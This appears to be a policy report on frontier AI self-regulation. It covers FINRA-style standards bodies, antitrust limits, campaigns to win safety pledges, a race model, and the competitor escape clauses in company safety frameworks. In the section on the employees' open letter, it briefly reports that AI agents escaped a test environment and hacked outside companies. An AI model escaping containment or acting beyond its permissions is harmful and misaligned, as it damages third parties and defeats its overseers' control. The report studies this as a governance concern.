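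- **Compulsion.** Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

The industry would provide most of the body's funding. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should make up a majority of the board, and that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. He also wanted it to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger grew serious enough.

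Two details weaken the plan. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model two days before release would still be taking part. And release triggers the review, but a company can use a dangerous model internally for months without releasing it. Hassabis also doesn't say who would decide when the tests were good enough to be compulsory. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, saw the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

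The proposal nevertheless won broad support. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and even David Sacks thought it better than direct government regulation, but Amodei preferred a licensing agency like the one that regulates aviation. Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that would put the new body under the SEC. By early August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, had listed Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick among the idea's supporters.

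### The authority without a supervisor

The White House plan then stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised Trump against the idea in a phone call, according to a CNN report that Scripps News carried. 李's Chinese summary of later reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that officials had drafted an executive order before Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the effort. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

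OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing a standards body. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* revealed the talks in mid-September, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed them on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to go ahead without government oversight and launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

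According to 李, the authority would support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also define what developers must do to keep voluntary promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, or how it would share that work with CAISI, which some members thought had too few resources. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers.

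Accrediting auditors could be the most useful of these jobs, because it would fill a gap in the White House Accord. But the Accord's signatories are due to hire their auditors by the end of December 2026, probably before the authority can accredit anyone.

Much of the industry is outside the plan. Only three of the six companies that signed the Accord are reported to be founders. The other three are Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The working group didn't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or the many developers of open models, although they could be included later if they had a sufficiently capable model. No Chinese company is reported to be involved. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

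Neither the three companies nor any major news agency appears to have confirmed that the authority exists. One news aggregator gives October as its founding date, but it is safer to treat the authority as a plan for now.

### What FINRA can do that a private body cannot

Hassabis and the three companies both took FINRA as their model, but the companies' version leaves out compulsory membership, which is what makes FINRA powerful. American law requires stockbrokers who deal with the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. The Heritage Foundation's *Reforming FINRA*, which counted 3,895 member firms and more than 640,000 registered individuals, explains that a firm has to close its brokerage business if FINRA revokes its membership.

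FINRA's other powers depend on this one. According to its *Delegation of Functions and Authority*, FINRA can examine and investigate its members, hold disciplinary hearings, impose fines, set entrance exams and restrict what a member may do. In 2015 it imposed $94 million in fines. A private association could get most of these powers by contract, with members agreeing in advance to inspections and fines. But a member facing a heavy fine could resign and carry on with its business, which a broker that leaves FINRA can't do.

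Lawfare describes self-regulatory organisations like FINRA as having compulsory membership, industry funding, rules with the force of law, and an agency that can direct or veto what they do. The SEC can therefore overrule FINRA if FINRA's members write rules to suit themselves. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers in this way, but Lawfare lists similar arrangements for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Congress could therefore choose another supervisor for AI, and might want one with more expertise in computing than in securities.

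FINRA's history gives some support for starting voluntarily. Congress allowed associations of brokers to register with the SEC in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor did so the following year. Membership became compulsory for every registered broker only in 1983. But the SEC supervised the association from the start, and Congress strengthened the SEC's control in 1975. The planned AI authority would begin with voluntary participation and no supervisor, and its founders might get used to that arrangement.

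Even a full copy of FINRA would have gaps. A rule about deployment in the United States would cover a foreign company that wanted American customers. But as Kahn points out, it would not stop a government from building a dangerous model for its own military. It also could do little about weights that a foreign developer had posted online for anyone to download.

An AI version of FINRA might also face constitutional problems. In November 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA had probably gone too far when it tried to expel a firm, Alpine Securities, without giving the SEC a chance to review the decision. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025) explains that the court relied on a doctrine that limits how far the government can hand its powers to private organisations. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that an AI body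 would face the same problem, because it could decide whether a product worth billions of dollars ever reached the market. The Alpine ruling suggests that letting a government agency review expulsions before they take effect would solve this, so the body would need a supervisor for legal as well as practical reasons.

### When members pay the examiner

The most obvious objection to an industry-funded body is that it may be too lenient with the companies that pay for it. Nguyen and colleagues compare such a body to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the firms whose bonds they rated.

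FINRA's record shows that having a supervisor doesn't fully solve this problem. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. Around 2021, FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". Kahn also cites SLCG, a consultancy, which found that FINRA didn't apply the label to any firm in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it.

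Politicians on both sides also have doubts about FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses it of favouring brokerages over small investors, and InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure* (2026) describes hearings in March at which some members of Congress questioned whether it should exist.

One reply is to give outsiders control of the board. Hassabis wants an independent majority, and FINRA already requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues are unconvinced, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. They propose instead that no AI company pay for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested", that the industry pay for shared testing equipment, and that public-interest organisations carry out the evaluations. Each company would also promise money and access to its models, including unreleased ones, in a single commitment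 lasting several years, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows that an examiner funded by the industry it inspects can still be strict, but AI developers lack the shared liability that gives nuclear operators a reason to want strict inspectors.

The standard may also end up requiring only what the members already do. If every member has to agree to the text, the least willing member in effect has a veto, and the others may welcome the excuse to do no more. The planned authority would face this risk because one of its jobs is to spell out promises that developers have already made. That job is still worth doing, because a vague promise is much easier to check once somebody has defined it, but it shouldn't count as a new safeguard.

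The main argument for accepting these faults is that frontier AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking, as the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) contends. This is a good reason to let an expert body write the detailed tests, but a weaker reason to let it work unsupervised, because an agency can veto bad rules without having to write all the rules itself.

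### Antitrust limits

American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal in themselves, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Competitors can therefore agree on a method for testing whether a model can help make a weapon with fairly little legal risk. An agreement to train models more slowly or delay releases looks much more like a limit on output, even if the real motive is safety.

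O'Keefe and colleagues note that genuine standard-setting has special legal protection, so it is a less risky way for developers to cooperate on safety. Under the statute they cite, courts must weigh the benefits of a standard-setting organisation's work before condemning it. But the statute covers only organisations with open and balanced procedures, including a right of appeal, and it doesn't protect the companies that take part. Three large developers therefore could not rely on it if they wrote rules in private.

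In September 2026 Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

Hassabis's exemption for less capable models answers part of this concern, because a start-up would have no obligations until its model reached the frontier. But the exemption doesn't help a company like Cohere if rivals set the threshold and design the tests it will one day have to pass. Having a supervisor oversee the standard-setting body would help more. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix commission rates without breaking antitrust law, because Congress had put the SEC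 in charge of those rates. A standard-setting body would probably need either a supervisor with similar authority or an explicit antitrust exemption from Congress to coordinate a slowdown, as Hassabis hopes it will.

### Dividing the work

Different bodies can write the standard, maintain the rules for auditors and carry out the tests. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), by David Manheim and co-authors, proposes a separate, permanent board to keep revising the methods auditors use, and cites similar bodies in accounting, aviation and other industries. The paper argues that just publishing another auditing standard can do harm, because inconsistent standards pile up and go out of date while companies ignore them.

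The argument is strongest where several auditors check several companies, as they soon will under the Accord. Without common rules, a company can choose the auditor with the easiest test, and nobody can compare the results. If the audited companies also chose the board's members, the conflict of interest would remain, so a board needs the same protections as any other body that maintains a standard.

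There is less reason to accept Nguyen and colleagues' recommendation to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of individual models. They are right that a certificate for one model soon goes out of date, but outside certification of processes had no detectable effect in Responsible Care. A body could certify processes and still require every new model to pass a few current tests, with a note on how uncertain the results are.

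An American body would also have to persuade other countries to accept it. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to be reluctant if American companies fund it, and suggest reserving seats for those governments from the start. Some scientists would rather start with an international body. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for one that would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). An international body would reach more abstainers than an American one could, but governments would have to agree on it first.

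Someone with a draft standard in late 2026 can't wait for a formal standards body or a supervised organisation to take it on. An industry group or a non-profit can publish a first version now, provided that it invites competitors and critics to take part, records how it decided disputed points, sets a date for the next revision and makes the text free. These steps slow the work somewhat, but they make it easier for the group to claim antitrust protection, and for a formal body or supervised organisation to take over the text later without starting again.

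## Persuading developers to adopt the standard

Publishing a draft and inviting comments will attract the developers that already agree with it. The rest need a reason to adopt the standard. Its promoters usually have little to offer or withhold themselves, so they have to get others, such as customers, employees or shareholders, to care whether a developer has adopted it.

### Who can put pressure on a developer

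Bad publicity costs companies money, though usually not much. Brayden King and Sarah Soule studied 342 protests against American corporations between 1962 and 1990. According to BYU News, the target's share price fell by 0.4 to 1.0% on average, mostly on the day of the protest and the day after. The drop was larger for companies that were rarely in the news, because investors learned something new from the protest. Journalists write about the leading AI developers every day, so investors probably learn very little from a protest outside one of their offices.

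In a study of boycotts, King (2011) found that large firms are vulnerable to both lost business and hostile coverage, but that spare resources help a firm avoid losing business. A good reputation also protects a firm's business at first, but makes the firm more vulnerable to hostile coverage. Frontier developers are large and well funded, so hostile coverage is likely to hurt them more than lost business, and it should hurt most at a company that advertises its caution.

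A developer with no consumer brand has less to fear from activists. Dixon (2016) found that far-reaching protests helped activists when the target was highly visible, and when state action or heavy media scrutiny supported them. *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* describes how activists reached obscure firms by campaigning against their suppliers and distributors, after which many companies that had felt safe began to regulate themselves. In AI, the equivalent targets would be the cloud companies that host other developers' models. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, began offering DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, and they could refuse to host models from developers without a safety framework. A developer they refused would lose some customers, but anyone could still download its open weights.

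Large buyers can write a standard into their contracts, much as the American government did with DNA screening. This works on developers that want those contracts, but not on those that give their models away. A buyer may also want less caution. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand staff at those two companies then urged their employers to resist similar pressure, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

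Employees have some power because skilled AI researchers are scarce and can easily find work elsewhere. Staff protests led to Google's 2018 promise on weapons, but as Wildeford recounts, the company later took part in a $1.2 billion contract with Israel and fired employees who protested against it. Staff pressure is weakest where few employees share the concern or where speaking out is dangerous, so it is unlikely to persuade the most reckless developers to adopt the standard.

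The evidence on investors is more encouraging. Kellogg School of Management (2020) summarises a study of companies targeted by New York City's pension funds, which found that the companies' plants cut their releases of toxic chemicals by 13% on average. The cuts happened on site and weren't explained by changes in reporting. *Through the mud or in the boardroom* (Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox) cites as a likely reason that risk analysts think shareholder activists may want what is good for the company, and so treat their complaints as a warning about future liabilities.

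The timing of a campaign also affects its results. *NGO Activism* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith, 2026) examined 2,500 campaigns by non-governmental organisations against American firms. Campaigns that coincided with a company's annual general meeting got a lot of attention but had little immediate influence. Those that began before the meeting made shareholder proposals more likely to succeed and improved the firm's environmental and social performance. Investors can use such proposals to influence Microsoft or Alphabet. They have less power at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, and a privately owned developer answers only to its backers.

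Insurers could be stricter than any of these groups, because they lose money when a client is careless. They help discipline American nuclear operators, which must have insurance to run a plant. No comparable rule requires AI developers to insure against a catastrophe, and the richest developers can pay for ordinary lawsuits themselves. For now, insurers are more likely to influence smaller companies whose customers require them to be insured.

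Fear of regulation can influence companies that don't care about the other reasons to adopt a standard, including foreign companies that want access to a market. China's proposed export ban seems to have influenced Tencent and Moonshot, which an American campaign group could hardly have done. The threat has to be believable, because a developer that expects no law will not sign a standard to avoid one.

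### What the cage-free campaigns achieved

Animal welfare groups have campaigned for voluntary pledges on an unusually large scale. They asked restaurants, shops and food manufacturers to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a fixed date, most often 2025, and then published lists of which companies had done so. By January 2026 the Open Wing Alliance (2026), a coalition of 84 of these groups, had counted more than 3,000 commitments.

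Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, reported the Alliance's figure that, as of July 2025, companies had kept 92% of pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier. Then more than 1,000 pledges came due in a single year. *Tactics In Practice*, a review by Faunalytics, a research group that supports animal advocates, reports that as of February 2026 companies had kept 64% of all pledges due by the end of 2025. That figure comes from Chicken Watch, a tracker that campaigners maintain.

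The 64% includes the older pledges, so the rate for those due in 2025 must have been lower. If the two groups were equally large, the 2025 rate would be about 35%. Some of these companies may just be late, since the tracker's count came only weeks after the deadline. The tracker also counts pledges rather than hens, so a small café chain counts as much as a supermarket.

Companies have done far worse on the Better Chicken Commitment, which covers chickens raised for meat, than on the egg pledge. It has five requirements, including more space and slower-growing breeds. By February 2026 companies had met 6% of the pledges due by 2025, and 76% of the companies with such pledges had published nothing about their progress. Faunalytics suggests this is because campaigners have worked on it for less time and because the egg pledge asks for one clear change. If an AI standard has many requirements,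 developers may likewise sign it without meeting them.

Companies also tend to keep pledges only where someone is pressing them to. In Media OutReach Newswire's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), campaigners list ten international companies that promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 and have not confirmed doing so in Asia. Unilever reports using 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania, from 2023, is 7%. It has said it will end its global commitment. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its American hotels complied in 2025, compared with none in Greater China.

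How fully a pledge is carried out depends on who controls the operation as well as where it is. Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation* reports that in several markets, franchised hotels lag roughly 20 to 50 percentage points behind hotels the brand manages itself. A developer's pledge could similarly fail to reach versions of its model that a partner modifies and sells.

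It is harder to show that the campaigns caused the pledges. Many large companies pledged right after campaigns against them, some announced the pledge jointly with the campaigners, and few pledged in periods without campaigns. But activists choose their targets and may prefer companies likely to give in, so their success rate could exaggerate the effect of pressure on a typical firm. For this reason, *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Lenox and Eesley, 2009) analyzes the choice of target and the firm's response together, using American environmental campaigns from 1988 to 2003.

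There is better evidence that the pledges changed how farmers keep hens. In Rethink Priorities' *The impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on animal welfare standards*, Samara Mendez and Jacob Peacock followed 44 countries over 13 years and corrected for cage-free laws and bird flu. Each extra pledge in a country was associated with a 0.035 percentage point rise in the share of hens living outside cages (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.06). At that rate, the 16 pledges Canadian companies made in 2017 would affect nearly 147,000 hens. Mendez and Peacock have only moderate confidence in the estimate, because some bias may remain.

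The comparison with cage-free pledges probably makes AI safety promises look easier to keep than they are. A restaurant can keep its pledge by changing egg supplier, and American producers put the extra cost of cage-free housing at 8 to 19% or more. A frontier AI developer has to make its own models safe, and it might lose the lead if it keeps a promise to delay one.

### Three attempts on AI developers

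In its 2025 Seoul tracker, the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, graded the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments on whether they had published a safety framework by the Paris summit that February. xAI released only a draft in time and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline in May, which the Midas Project publicised, and published the final version in August. The tracker may have helped, but xAI also had another reason to finish, because about three weeks before publishing the final version it had signed the safety chapter of the EU code, which requires a framework.

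Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document, which was short, about three weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter to Google DeepMind, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to say which outsiders had tested each model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. In November it launched Gemini 3 Pro and published a safety framework report the same month. By then Google had signed the EU code and California had passed its frontier AI law, and either could explain the improvement without the letter.

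On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all of them at companies that build frontier models. They wanted Washington to back work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools were for slowing development if that ever became necessary. The headline of CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) therefore overstates the request.

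Amodei signed the letter, so it was not a revolt against management. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI at some point and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the government. Over the next four months the White House Accord appeared, Amodei called for mandatory rules, and Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits.

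The letter may not have caused all this. A week before it was published, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that this incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The incident could have prompted both the signatures and the later change in what executives said. The Accord's four layers deal with controls and audits, whereas the employees had asked for the means to slow down, which is some evidence that the letter did not have a strong effect. The letter did put more than a thousand insiders on record, which may make it harder for their employers to claim that only outsiders are worried.

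### Praising or attacking a weak pledge

Campaigners disagree about how to respond when a company promises something useful but inadequate. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, once ran a section headed "Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient" in its newsletter. One reader agreed but objected to the tone, arguing that companies had adopted the best self-governance then available and critics had told them it meant nothing. A company that expects this reaction has little reason to make another promise.

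The same reader thought that critics underestimate the consequences of breaking a pledge. A company that breaks its pledge looks untrustworthy to its staff and regulators, and it may face lawsuits if it used the pledge in advertising or told shareholders about it. Internal habits also help keep a pledge in place, because a large company finds it easier to create a safety team than to get rid of one.

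Another reader sympathised but worried that, if it took so long to get companies to write these first guidelines, the next step might come too late. Praise can also protect a company that deserves little of it. Wildeford, who thinks people should applaud voluntary commitments, concedes that companies often make bold promises while the public is watching and quietly withdraw them later. *Keeping Up Appearances*, a study of boycotts, presents companies' responses to activists as attempts to repair their image, and a company can repair its image without changing what it does. Praise could also weaken support for a law.

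Much of this disagreement is about whether companies sign because they expect credit. If they do, scorning all of them removes a reason to sign. If they sign mainly to head off regulation, praise gives them what they want in return for too little. Both motives are probably common, and the egg campaigners have found a workable compromise, which is to praise and attack companies by name. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (August 2026) put Hershey and Campbell's in a "Hall of Fame" for keeping their pledges, and Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods in a "Hall of Shame" for removing theirs. Faunalytics adds that radical groups can make moderate ones more successful, so different organisations can do the praising and the attacking.

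AI campaigners should avoid lists that shame only the companies that broke a promise. A company that never made a promise doesn't appear on them, which makes it safer not to make one.

### A procedure for promoters

1. **Choose whom to approach.** Sign up one or two willing developers quickly, so that you can truthfully tell the rest that competitors are joining. Then spend most of your effort on the riskiest developer that some channel can reach, because its adoption removes the most risk and may tip others. For each abstainer, write down who could influence it. If you can't name anybody, move on.

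2. **Start in private, with help.** Bring model documents and an engineer who has put the standard into practice elsewhere. Ask for a few specific changes with dates, and make the developer say which countries, partners and internal uses the promise covers. If the company has shareholders who vote, begin well before the annual meeting.

3. **Publish a page on every developer, including those that never signed.** For each abstainer, give the date you asked, the exact request and its reply in its own words. Keep refusals separate from silence, and from requirements that don't fit the company's models. Let each company correct factual errors before publication, and don't guess at motives. Put adopters on the same page and credit them for particular things they have done.

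4. **Escalate through other people.** If a developer ignores the deadline, take the page to its cloud providers, large customers, investors and legislators. When it moves, record the other events of those weeks too, or you'll credit your campaign with the effects of a new law or a security breach.

5. **Decide in advance when to stop.** Faunalytics warns that the last holdouts can be disproportionately expensive to win. In the five-developer example, winning over one reckless abstainer cuts the total annual risk by 6.8 percentage points, but winning a fourth adopter when all five began equally safe cuts it by only 1.5. A costly campaign may be worth it in the first case and not in the second. Stop sooner if the holdout will join only on terms that weaken the standard for everyone, or if nobody you can reach has any influence over it, and put the remaining effort into a law or into preparing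 the adopters for a rival that won't follow.

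## Deciding what adopters do when rivals do not follow

When a rival does not adopt the standard, each adopter has to decide whether to keep its burdensome safeguards anyway. It is better to settle this while writing the standard than in the week a rival launches something dangerous. Suppose the standard requires developers to hold back a dangerous model until they can protect its weights from theft. A drafter can write that requirement in three ways.

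An unconditional commitment applies whatever rivals do, and it lowers the adopter's risk for as long as the adopter keeps it. When the adopter delays a launch to meet it, rivals can use the time to catch up or win customers, although they also have less need to hurry. Outsiders can easily recognise a breach, because any launch without the promised protection is one, but they may doubt that a company would keep a promise that could ruin it.

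A conditional commitment takes effect only if rivals make the same commitment. Until then, the adopter's risk does not change. Rivals have some reason to join, because joining also slows the adopter down. But an adopter that expects no rival to join can make the promise without giving anything up, so outsiders learn little from it about how the adopter would behave under pressure.

An escape clause lets the adopter drop a commitment if an abstainer is about to overtake it. The adopter's risk falls while it keeps the commitment and rises again if it uses the clause. Rivals that benefit from the adopter's caution have a reason not to trigger the clause. Outsiders' trust depends mostly on who decides when the clause applies.

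A company can make a conditional commitment ("we will wait if our rivals wait") or a commitment with an escape clause ("we will wait unless our rivals don't"). The two differ when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, which is common among developers that keep their security and unreleased models secret. In that situation, a company with an escape clause has to keep its safeguards, but one with a conditional commitment never has to introduce them.

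### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which only the winner's system matters. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety offsets one unit of capability. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

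A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI itself and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is the enmity between the teams. Everybody gets 0 in a disaster. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but it finds a rival building a safe AI as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. The trailing team can win if its safety level is slightly more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses a safety level of s:

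1. Overtaking gives the trailing team a payoff of about s − 0.3.
2. Letting the leader win gives it s × (1 − 0.5), or 0.5s.
3. Overtaking is therefore better if s − 0.3 is more than 0.5s, which happens when s is above 0.6.

The leader therefore chooses 0.6, the highest level at which the trailing team won't overtake it, and the chance of disaster is 40%. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take full precautions.

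Extra teams make a close race more likely. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and all the teams know the results, the winner's average safety level with n teams is:

Average safety = [1 − (1 − e)ⁿ⁺¹] ÷ [(n + 1)e]

The average chance of disaster rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five when enmity is 0.5, and from 67% to 83% when enmity is 1.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information about capabilities also increases the danger. If two teams with an enmity of 1 know nothing about either team's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 67%. Teams that know they are nearly equal in capability cut their precautions almost to nothing. Knowing about a rival's safeguards can instead reduce the danger, because it lets the teams hold each other to a deal.

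### What the three promises do in the model

The original model does not include commitments, but they are easy to add to the two-team example. In the table, the lead stays at 0.3 and the enmity at 0.5.

| Situation | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Trailing team's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promises | Leader | 0.6 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Leader alone takes full precautions | Trailing team | About 0.7 | 30% | 0.35 | 0.70 |
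| Both take full precautions | Leader | 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A leader that commits unconditionally loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls from 40% to 30% because the trailing team can win while cutting fewer precautions. This counts against the common claim that restraint by one company only helps careless rivals. But the result depends heavily on the size of the lead. If the lead is 0.4, the same commitment raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%, because the leader could have won fairly safely and the trailing team has to cut more precautions to overtake it.

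Both teams are better off if both take full precautions than if neither promises anything. But the trailing team could do better still by secretly cutting its safety to 0.7 and winning. A conditional commitment or an escape clause can prevent this if the leader would notice and respond in time, because the trailing team would then end up with 0.30 instead of 0.50. Neither works if the leader would notice only after losing.

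The case for an escape clause is stronger when the trailing team doesn't believe in the danger at all and takes no precautions. If the leader takes full precautions, it loses, and disaster is certain. The leader can still win if it cuts its safety to just under 0.3, which leaves about a 70% chance of disaster. That is still terrible, but slightly better than certain disaster.

The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that everybody knows how large the risk is, and that teams never share safety methods. It leaves out customers and regulators. It also has only one winner, whereas in reality several frontier developers release AI systems at the same time, and an accident at any of them matters. These simplifications mean the percentages are not forecasts, but the model does show that the best promise depends on how close the rival is, how reckless it is, and whether anyone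 can see what it is doing.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic has tried more than one of these designs. According to Williams and Freund, it used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause alone if necessary.

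A footnote made the promise less absolute. In the 2023 version, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely to be imminent. The 2024 version made this exception much broader, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act.

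Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy (February 2026) dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. The policy's threshold table now separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

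Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the starting position. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts with less demanding safeguards and promises stricter ones only if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

### The appendix on competitors

The conditional promises are in an appendix. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research. In version 3.4, Anthropic makes three:

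- If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk. It will delay its own work until it can.
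- If it has strong evidence that a competitor has introduced a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. It doesn't promise to delay anything in this case.

Neither of Anthropic's two promises to delay applies if even one careless competitor is close to the frontier. Uncertainty also releases Anthropic from both, since each requires clear or strong evidence about other companies. The promise for when Anthropic is in the lead also applies when caution is least of a disadvantage. In the race model, a leader with a large enough lead takes full precautions even without a promise. The danger is greatest in a close race, where the appendix promises a delay only if every close competitor can make a strong argument for safety.

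Anthropic says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If it decides that the industry's overall risk is high but goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the risk report. These rules make it harder for the company to use competition as an excuse without disclosing it, although its executives still decide whether the comparison is important enough to need that approval.

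The appendix became more relevant in November, when Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. The first promise would take effect only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its own safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed and assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach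 to the most serious risks.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism. Its trigger is still clearer than the one in Anthropic's 2024 policy, because outsiders can see a release but not that a company is about to pass a threshold. OpenAI also rules out simply copying the least careful company. But it alone decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and whether lowering its own would do any harm.

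Google DeepMind believes its security levels achieve little unless the whole field applies them, which is a reason to make strict security conditional on rivals' adoption. But outsiders can't tell from this which rivals have to comply, or what Google would do if most of them did. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the version of the framework that Google published in April 2026, considered it an improvement overall but found that the company still relied on its own judgement, with limited external accountability.

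DeepSeek's new policy works like an automatic escape clause, because its levels depend on what rivals have released.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that gives his personal views. He accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and says the company is responsible for that. But he thinks such a promise was a mistake from the start. He thinks safety frameworks exist to make companies work harder on safeguards, to test practices that could later become law, and to build agreement about the risks, and he never saw a voluntary pause as a main goal.

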